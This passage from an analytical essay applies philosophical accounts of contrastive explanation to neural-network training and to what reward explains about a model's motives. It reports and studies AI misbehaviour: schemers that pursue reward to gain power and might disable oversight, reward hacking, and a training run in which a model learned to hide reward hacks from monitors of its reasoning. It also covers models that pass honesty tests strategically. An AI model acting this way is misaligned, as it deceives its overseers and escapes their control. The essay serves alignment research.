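In the actual order, only the second case affected the output. Removing either case shifts the output by 0.5 on average over both orders, so the two are equally influential on average. The middle column is the relevant one for explaining why this model outputs 1, while the last column is more useful for choosing data for future runs whose order can't be controlled.

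### Explaining a chance outcome against its alternative

If runs differ only in their seeds, one might attribute the difference in what they learned to chance. Some philosophers would then conclude that nobody can explain why one run learned Nested rather than Equal-Count.

Wesley Salmon considered a random draw from an urn in which 20 per cent of the balls are green and the rest are red. He thought the draw can explain why you drew a green ball, even though green was unlikely, but he denied that it explains why you drew a green ball rather than a red one. Sober reports Salmon's position in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*.

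Lewis defended the same combination of views. We explain chance events all the time, yet it seems essential to chance that one thing happens rather than another for no reason. He thought both claims were right because they concern different questions. A plain why-question is a request for information about an event's causal history, and even a chance event has one. A contrastive question is a request for a difference between the actual history and the one the alternative would have had. When the outcome is truly a matter of chance, the two histories do not differ, so the question has no positive answer. Lewis held that this is true whatever the probabilities, so even when an outcome had a 99 per cent chance, we cannot explain why it happened rather than its alternative.

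For plain questions, Lewis preferred an account by Peter Railton, in which we derive the event's chance, high or low, from the laws of nature and then add that the event happened. A radon-222 atom has a 50 per cent chance of decaying within the next 3.825 days. If one atom decays in that time and another does not, their explanations differ only in the final remark about what happened. This illustrates why Lewis thought nothing was left to explain the contrast. *The Explanation of Chance Events* argues that an event with a substantial explanation can still, in one sense, happen for no reason, if its chance was settled beforehand.

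Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this position "an untenable compromise". He argues that if we can explain chance events at all, we can also explain why they happened rather than their alternatives. His test requires only that a factor change the probability of the fact, given that either the fact or the foil happened. Suppose someone replaces a fair coin with one that has a 0.9 probability of landing heads, and it lands heads. The replacement raised the probability of heads, so it is relevant to why the coin landed heads rather than tails, although tails was still possible.

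Sober also thinks some chance outcomes have contrastive explanations, but he finds Hitchcock's test too weak. Suppose the new coin favours tails but lands heads. Replacing the coin changed the probability of heads, so it passes the test, but it does not seem to be the reason the coin landed heads. Sober therefore requires an explanation to cite something that caused the fact, prevented the foil, and made the fact more probable than the foil. On this account, the contents of the urn can explain why a ball was red rather than green, or green rather than purple, but never why it was green rather than red.

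The two tests give different results for some of Li and colleagues' networks. No one-layer network learned Nested, but some with three layers did. Having three layers rather than one therefore raised the probability of Nested, which satisfies Hitchcock's test but not Sober's, because Equal-Count was still the more common result. Sober's verdict seems better, because anyone who knew that three-layer networks learn Equal-Count more often than Nested would still wonder why a particular one learned Nested.

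### What a seed explains

A training run differs from a radon atom because its random numbers only look random. The seed, the data and the program allow only one result, provided that the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order. Lewis's reason for giving up therefore doesn't apply. If a run with seed 17 learned Nested, a run that learned Equal-Count would have had to differ in some way, such as in its starting weights or the order of its data. Sober's account leads to the same conclusion, since the full details of the run give Nested a probability of 1 and Equal-Count a probability of 0.

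Even so, "because the seed was 17" is a poor explanation. Lewis discusses a similar one, a doctor's claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". He notes that this is not completely empty, because it rules out some possibilities, such as opium merchants secretly giving the patient a different drug. Citing the seed likewise rules out differences in data or design between the two runs, so the cause must lie in the starting weights, the order of the examples, or both.

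The seed number does not identify any property of the starting weights that would carry over to other runs. Weights from seeds 17 and 18 are no more alike than weights from seeds 17 and 5,000, so we can't use the result for one seed to predict the result for the next. Seed 17 would even give different weights in a program that used its random numbers in another order. In the two-weight model, by contrast, we know that the result depends on the gap between the starting weights, whatever the seed.

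One way to look for such a property in larger networks is to train repeatedly from the same starting weights with different data orders. If every run learned Nested, something about those weights would be responsible, and researchers could try to find out what. This may fail, because the cause can be a particular combination of starting weights and data order, as it may have been in Yang and Park's experiment.

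Comparing seeds is more immediately useful for studying mechanisms. Saphra argues that if a structure and a behaviour are correlated across many otherwise similar runs, they are probably linked. Li and colleagues found their revealing attention patterns this way. But this correlation doesn't explain why a given run acquired the structure.

### This run and this share of runs

Suppose a program chooses both starting weights of the two-weight model at random, with every value between −1 and 1 equally likely, and then trains on the original single case. The first weight ends at 0.9 or more whenever the starting gap, *w*₁ − *w*₂, is at least 0.8, which happens in 18 per cent of runs. (On a graph of all possible starting points, those with a large enough gap fill a triangle of area 0.72 in a square of area 4.) If the program chooses values between −0.5 and 0.5 instead, the share falls to 2 per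 cent.

A particular run ended with a first weight of at least 0.9 because its starting gap was large enough. About 18 per cent of runs end this way, rather than 2 per cent, because of the range of the starting weights. The range does not explain the individual result, since it was the same for the runs that ended lower. Nor does one run's gap explain the share, which a single run hardly affects. Loss explains neither the result nor the share, because every run ends with a loss of zero.

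We could work out from a list of the starting gaps in 100 runs exactly how many ended at 0.9 or above, perhaps 21. But we could not learn from the list that we should expect about 18, or that a narrower range would have made such results rare. Sober makes a similar point about 1,000 draws from the urn. A physical account of every draw could explain the color of each ball, but it might consist of 1,000 separate explanations. The proportion of green balls in the urn explains less about each draw but more about the pattern. Sober counts both detail and unity as virtues of an explanation, so neither account replaces the other.

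Experiments on real networks mostly explain the share of networks that learn a given algorithm. For example, Wang and Murfet's almost-nested strings explain why the share that learned Nested fell to zero, but not why any particular seed had led to Nested before.

Some researchers doubt that a theory of training is possible, because training involves so much randomness. Biderman and colleagues reply that thermodynamics and genetics successfully use statistics to study random processes. They also note that developers can already predict a large model's final loss fairly accurately from its size and the computing power available. But developers can't use such a forecast to determine which of two equally good algorithms the model will learn, or how often training will produce each one.

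Evidence on this is scarce for large models. Saphra says in Quanta Magazine that companies seldom release checkpoints from training, and outsiders can examine a second run of the same large model even more rarely. Researchers with only one run to study may learn exactly how a mechanism works without knowing whether nearly every run would produce it or hardly any would.

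## What training on good behaviour explains about a model's motives

Companies want their models to behave well even on requests that never came up in training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe AI alignment as the problem of ensuring that a system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. They quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if we cannot easily interfere with a machine once it is running, its purpose had better be the one "which we really desire". But nobody knows how to put a purpose into a neural network directly, so developers reward good behaviour in training and hope that it comes from the purpose they had in mind.

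If a model behaves well on every training task, reward explains why it behaves well rather than badly on those tasks, but not why it has the intended motive rather than another that would have earned the same reward. This is the earlier argument about loss, with motives in place of algorithms. To apply it, we need to know what a motive is and whether different motives do earn the same reward.

### What counts as a motive

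In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to act in ways that led to high rewards. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns to write code, where the reward on each task is the number of tests the code passes plus a score from a reward model. The model might do well because it wants its code to pass the tests, or because it wants the reward itself. Or it might have a long-term goal, such as a world with as many paperclips as possible, and expect to gain more influence over the world by doing well in training.

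Saying that a network "wants" something suggests a great deal about what goes on inside it. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word only to predict what a model will do, and they count even "an opening bracket should have a closing bracket after it" as a possible motivation. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can objectively measure whether a system pursues goals.

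A cautious definition avoids most of this dispute. If two models behave alike in training but differently on new inputs, the internal differences responsible are differences in motive. By this definition, a network that follows Nested and one that follows Equal-Count have different motives, though that would be an odd way to describe them.

The definition does not require the network to store a goal, and a stored goal might not settle what a system does. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital system whose explicit objective is to avoid malpractice lawsuits. It asks a language model for many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it had an enormous number of plans to choose from, they expect it to pick plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having staff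 clean the operating room constantly and never operate. We need to know about the plans and the classifier's mistakes, as well as the objective, to predict what the system will do.

### Motives that earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris use a diagram of causes and effects to work out which motives training favours. In their coding example, passing tests and pleasing the reward model both cause high reward. High reward causes whatever produced the behaviour to keep its influence on the model after training. That influence may lead to long-term power, which may lead to paperclips. A motive does well in training if acting on it causes the motive to keep its influence. In the simplest version of the diagram, three kinds of motive do as well as possible.

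- Fitness-seekers aim at keeping their influence, or at something that leads to it closely, such as reward.
- Schemers aim at something that their influence would make possible later, such as paperclips, and pursue reward as a means to it.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives, for example one for each way of scoring the model's work, which together produce the best-rewarded behaviour.

Reward explains why a model has a motive of one of these kinds rather than one that earns less reward, but not why the model is a schemer rather than a kludge. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), points out that the three kinds produce the same behaviour in training, including cheating whenever that earns more reward. After training, a schemer might disable the systems that oversee it, while a kludge might behave much as it did in training.

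The motive that developers intended often earns less reward than all three. If a test contains a mistake, a model that wants to write correct code will fail it, while a model that wants to pass tests will write whatever the test accepts. Earning reward through such unintended shortcuts is called reward hacking. Here the difference in reward explains why the model learned to pass the tests rather than to write correct code. With a flawless reward, the intended motive would at best earn as much as the others, so reward could not explain why a model learned it. Explaining motives by reward therefore tends to work well when something has gone wrong, but it gives developers little reassurance that nothing has.

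Mallen and Shlegeris leave open the possibility that a model finishes training with the intended motives. Training usually stops long before only the best-rewarded motives remain, and many current models never learn some reward hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never happened to try them. Mallen and Shlegeris compare reward to evidence in Bayesian inference, where the result also depends on a prior. Their prior includes everything apart from reward that makes one motive more likely than another, and these factors favour different motives. A single general motive may need fewer weights than a collection of narrow ones, which favours schemers and reward-seekers over kludges. But a schemer has to work out why doing well now will serve its distant goal, so any pressure towards quick computation counts against it. And if a schemer only ever pursues reward in training,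 the rest of its goal may disappear, leaving an ordinary reward-seeker.

All of these motives are plausible and worth worrying about, but the post doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Its approach would help even less if motives depended heavily on accidents early in training. Suppose a model tries a shortcut a few times, is penalized, and never tries it again, although a subtler version would have earned reward. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their approach would not help much with such a model. We would need to know the history of its training run to explain its motives.

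Companies also test models before release, which can distinguish motives that earn the same reward in training. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it expects the developers to retrain it. A model that wants influence after release refuses, because accepting could prevent its release. But a model with the intended motive also refuses, so the test identifies reward-seekers without distinguishing the best outcome from one of the worst. If developers discard every model that fails, they may favour schemers that are good at passing tests.

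### A simple motive with a higher loss

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a case in which the aligned solution has the lowest possible loss, while a misaligned solution has a slightly higher loss but a lower local learning coefficient. The formula for the odds between two solutions implies that a Bayesian learner prefers the misaligned one until it has seen enough data.

If training behaved like this and produced the misaligned solution, loss could not explain the result even in part, because the aligned solution would have had a lower loss. Better data would not be enough to prevent this unless there was also more of it.

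The argument assumes that misaligned solutions are simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest they may be, because following human values requires accurately grasping many rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions, while a rough heuristic may comply with those values on most training inputs. They also worry about unwanted patterns that run throughout the data. For example, a very capable system could learn that human decisions are often worse than its own, and sideline people without openly contradicting them. Compressing a trained model to run on a phone could increase the risk, because compression usually trades some accuracy for simplicity.

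These suggestions may be right, but the paper reports no coefficients for an aligned and a misaligned solution. In the experiment it cites as support, small transformers first approached a general solution with a low coefficient and later moved to a memorized one with a higher coefficient. This fits the theory, but the simpler solution was the general one, which is usually the one people want.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a reason to doubt that good motives are especially complicated for a language model. Early in their development, models learn to predict a vast amount of human writing, which requires some grasp of what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty". A model can understand honesty without being honest, but a motive that uses concepts the network already has might take few additional constraints on the weights, even if spelling it out would fill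 thousands of pages. Similarly, two-layer networks learned Nested even though it takes longer to state than Equal-Count.

### Counting the goals that would earn high reward

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines how likely training is to produce a schemer, and compares schemers with other models that may also do well in training. "Training saints" pursue the goal that training rewards, such as collecting gold coins. Reward-on-the-episode seekers value reward for its own sake within the episode, which is the period of time that training gives them reason to care about. Other models pursue a different goal that happened to correlate with reward, and don't aim at reward itself. A schemer has a goal that extends beyond the episode, and seeks reward because it expects this to bring power later.

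One of his arguments is that more possible schemers than non-schemers would earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect to get a schemer. A training saint or a model that values reward must have a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all such goals give it a reason to do well in training. Arguments of this kind are common in discussions of AI risk. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives their general form: if we draw from a space that contains many more *X*s than *Y*s, and have no strong reason to expect a *Y*, we should expect an *X*.

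Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves serious consideration unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this version is "not especially principled".

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. They describe a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums and 19,999 possible answers. The number of input-output tables that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits, and only a minute fraction of those tables get even half of the remaining sums right. Yet trained networks do learn to add new numbers. Training can also find solutions that generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing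 on new data, and produced networks with nearly perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on a test set. The weights of these networks were often close to those of networks that generalized well.

In the parenthesis task, 167,960 strings of twenty symbols alone have equal counts but improper nesting, and the training labels do not restrict how a network classifies any of them. If every way of labelling those strings had been equally likely, nearly every network would have scored about 50 per cent on unfamiliar strings, with no discernible pattern in its answers. Instead, Li and colleagues' networks fell into a few groups, most of which followed a recognizable rule. Here too, counting possible labellings was a very poor way to predict the result. But some of the networks learned Nested and others learned Equal-Count, so the failure of the counting argument does not mean that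 training finds the rule a developer had in mind.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, under which we treat all possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. In van Fraassen's example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If every length is equally likely, half of the cubes have sides of 1 centimetre or less. But if every volume is equally likely, only an eighth do, because a cube with 1-centimetre sides has an eighth of the volume of the largest cube.

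Several commenters on the essay think its parody misses the real argument. They would count weight settings or programs rather than input-output tables. More settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalize. It may still favour schemers, because a capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its distant goal is, so that goal can vary freely. Another commenter asks what the counting still adds once we have weighted some possibilities more than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

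When some possibilities are more likely than others, the conclusion depends on their probabilities, not on how many there are. In the two-weight model, we could calculate the share of runs with a given result because the starting weights came from a known range. Nobody knows the corresponding share of training runs that produce a schemer. Counting goals also assumes that each model has a single goal, but Mallen and Shlegeris mention that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, rarely schemes, and does so for animal welfare in some contexts and for harmlessness in others.

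Carlsmith also considers how a schemer's goal might arise, and reward plays a different role in each story. In one, a long-term goal develops for unrelated reasons and survives because it correlates with reward. Reward then explains why training did not remove the goal, but not why it appeared. In another, training gives the model a long-term goal because such a goal motivates it to pursue reward. Reward then explains why the model has a long-term goal at all, but not why it has that particular goal, such as making paperclips. A serious objection to this second story, in Carlsmith's view, is that gradient descent would have to build the schemer through tiny changes that each improve the reward.

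Belrose and Pope doubt that networks have inner goals for training to choose between. They compare the worry that good behaviour in training fits more than one goal to a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about frogs. Where most small black dots are flies, a frog that aims at black dots eats as well as one that aims at flies, so natural selection cannot favour either aim. They answer that a frog has no such precise aim, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This is a fair reply to Fodor, but a frog will still either snap at a black pellet or not, and alignment researchers worry about what a model will do in similarly unusual situations.

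| Position | What it compares | Measure over motives | Reward or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and Shlegeris | best-rewarded motives and others | reward combined with a prior from several sources | equal among the three best-rewarded kinds |
| Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues | a simple misaligned solution and the intended one | volume of nearby weights that work almost as well | slightly better for the intended one |
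| Carlsmith | schemers and other models | number of goals, or of ways to become a schemer | high for both |
| Belrose and Pope | schemers and models that generalize as people want | none over goals; they rely on how trained networks behave | high for both |

### Bad advice on one subject or on all of them

Experiments can test some of this by training models on narrow data and checking how they behave elsewhere. Further training on insecure code or risky financial advice can make a well-behaved language model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. A model could fit the same financial data by giving bad advice about money and behaving normally otherwise, so fitting the data alone doesn't explain why models become generally rather than narrowly misaligned.

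Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach, judging by its efficiency and stability. This is the right sort of answer because it cites a difference between the solution the model learned and the one it didn't. If stability means that small changes to the weights do little harm, it is also similar to having a low local learning coefficient.

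Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to reach the narrow solution. They repeatedly trained a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, changing only the schedule that sets the size of the training steps. They tried 29 schedules, according to the conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* In some, the steps shrank smoothly, and in others they grew and shrank in cycles. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions. They found no pair with a meaningful difference, and the small differences they saw shrank as they added test questions.

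In most of their experiments, lower training loss went with more misalignment on other subjects, so loss helps explain why one run became more misaligned than another that had learned less. But a model that gave bad advice only about money could also have had a low loss, so loss does not explain why the misalignment spread. The training schedule does not explain the spread either, since it happened under every schedule, just as the random seed could not explain a mistake that all of McCoy and colleagues' copies made. The cause is more likely to be something the runs shared, such as the original model or the data. However, the experiments covered only one model and one subject, and there may be a way to fit the data without the misalignment spreading that no change of schedule would reach.

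The original model seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues used its internal activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, to predict between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in how harmless its answers would be afterwards. The data matter too. The researchers took chemistry questions from a public website and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more, and since the questions were the same, the difference must have come from the answers.

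Like training on bad advice, training a model to stop refusing requests in one area can cause misalignment in others, as Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*.

### Changing what the same behaviour means

Developers can also keep rewarding the same behaviour but change the instructions that come with it. Mallen and Shlegeris describe this method, inoculation prompting, as a way to help preserve a model's tendency to follow instructions through training. Suppose a coding task rewards a shortcut that the instructions forbid. A model that takes the shortcut has disobeyed, and training strengthens whatever led it to disobey. If the instructions allow the shortcut, the same code earns the same reward, but an obedient model could have written it.

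Under the new instructions, obedience fits the model's behaviour, but so does reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker would take the shortcut under either set of instructions. The new instructions only remove the disadvantage that obedience had before, so reward no longer explains why a model would learn to disobey rather than obey. Whether it learns to obey depends on the prior, and its response when later instructions forbid a shortcut again would be evidence of what it learned.

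Later training can also leave the original problem in place. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model, studied by Anthropic researchers, that was motivated to reward hack when writing code but behaved well in conversation. Its good behaviour in conversation was therefore poor evidence about its motives when writing code.

### Pressure on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. A training run at Google suggests how penalizing a model whose reasoning reveals a shortcut could go wrong.

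Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google analysed the run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning itself. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while hacking-related features became 26 per cent more common in the answers. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

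Suppose that a batch of answers at the start contained 100 hacks, of which the model mentioned 89. If hacks increased in line with those features, a similar batch at the end would contain 126, of which the model would mention about 80. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to about 46, but anyone who counted only the mentioned ones would have thought that hacking was declining.

The pressure on the reasoning explains why the model hacked silently rather than openly. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, the amount of hacking language stayed roughly constant, which supports this explanation. But the pressure does not explain why the model hacked at all, because not hacking would also have kept talk of hacking out of its reasoning. If hacking still raised the rest of its score, silent hacking earned more reward than not hacking. None of this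 shows that the model had a motive to deceive anyone, since training may only have made certain words less likely.

Training a model to give reasons for its rules could have the same problem. A model that acts on the reasons and one that has only learned to recite them would earn equal reward, unless some tasks led them to behave differently.

### Whether wider training would remove the ties

Developers can try training on more varied tasks, until no two motives that matter earn the same reward. This sometimes works very well. In one case, mentioned in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, a program was trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. The problem went away when researchers put the coin in random places in just a couple of per cent of the training games. Going right then earned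 less than collecting the coin, so reward could explain why the program learned to collect the coin instead. Adding labelled strings such as `))((` to the parenthesis task would have a similar effect.

Mallen and Shlegeris argue that training on varied tasks also makes a kludge of narrow motives less likely, because such a kludge would probably do badly on a new kind of task. But scheming is a general motive too. A capable schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, and would behave just as well on any other task it took to be part of training, so adding more ordinary tasks does not help distinguish it from a model with good motives. To do that, developers need a situation in which the model believes it can gain power without getting caught. They can fake one, and a schemer that falls for the fake will lose reward. Whether this works depends on how well the model can tell a fake opportunity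 from a real one.

This also weakens Belrose and Pope's argument from the success of deep learning. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, partly because networks usually generalize well to new data. But a schemer would also do well on the same data. Good generalization is therefore evidence that networks won't behave wildly outside the training set, but it is much weaker evidence that they behave well for the right reasons.

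The view that such models are rare at present has better support. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, says that current models mostly seem to seek reward or a grader's approval rather than plot towards a long-term goal. He adds that a model with a real long-term goal could look exactly like one that was only gaming a test, and he expects this to matter more as companies train models on longer tasks.

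Even if training completely determined a model's motives, they could change after training ended. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the original post left out the effects of a model reflecting on its own aims, which might matter more than anything in training. Models that share memories and learn from one another after release could also pass on motives that no developer rewarded.
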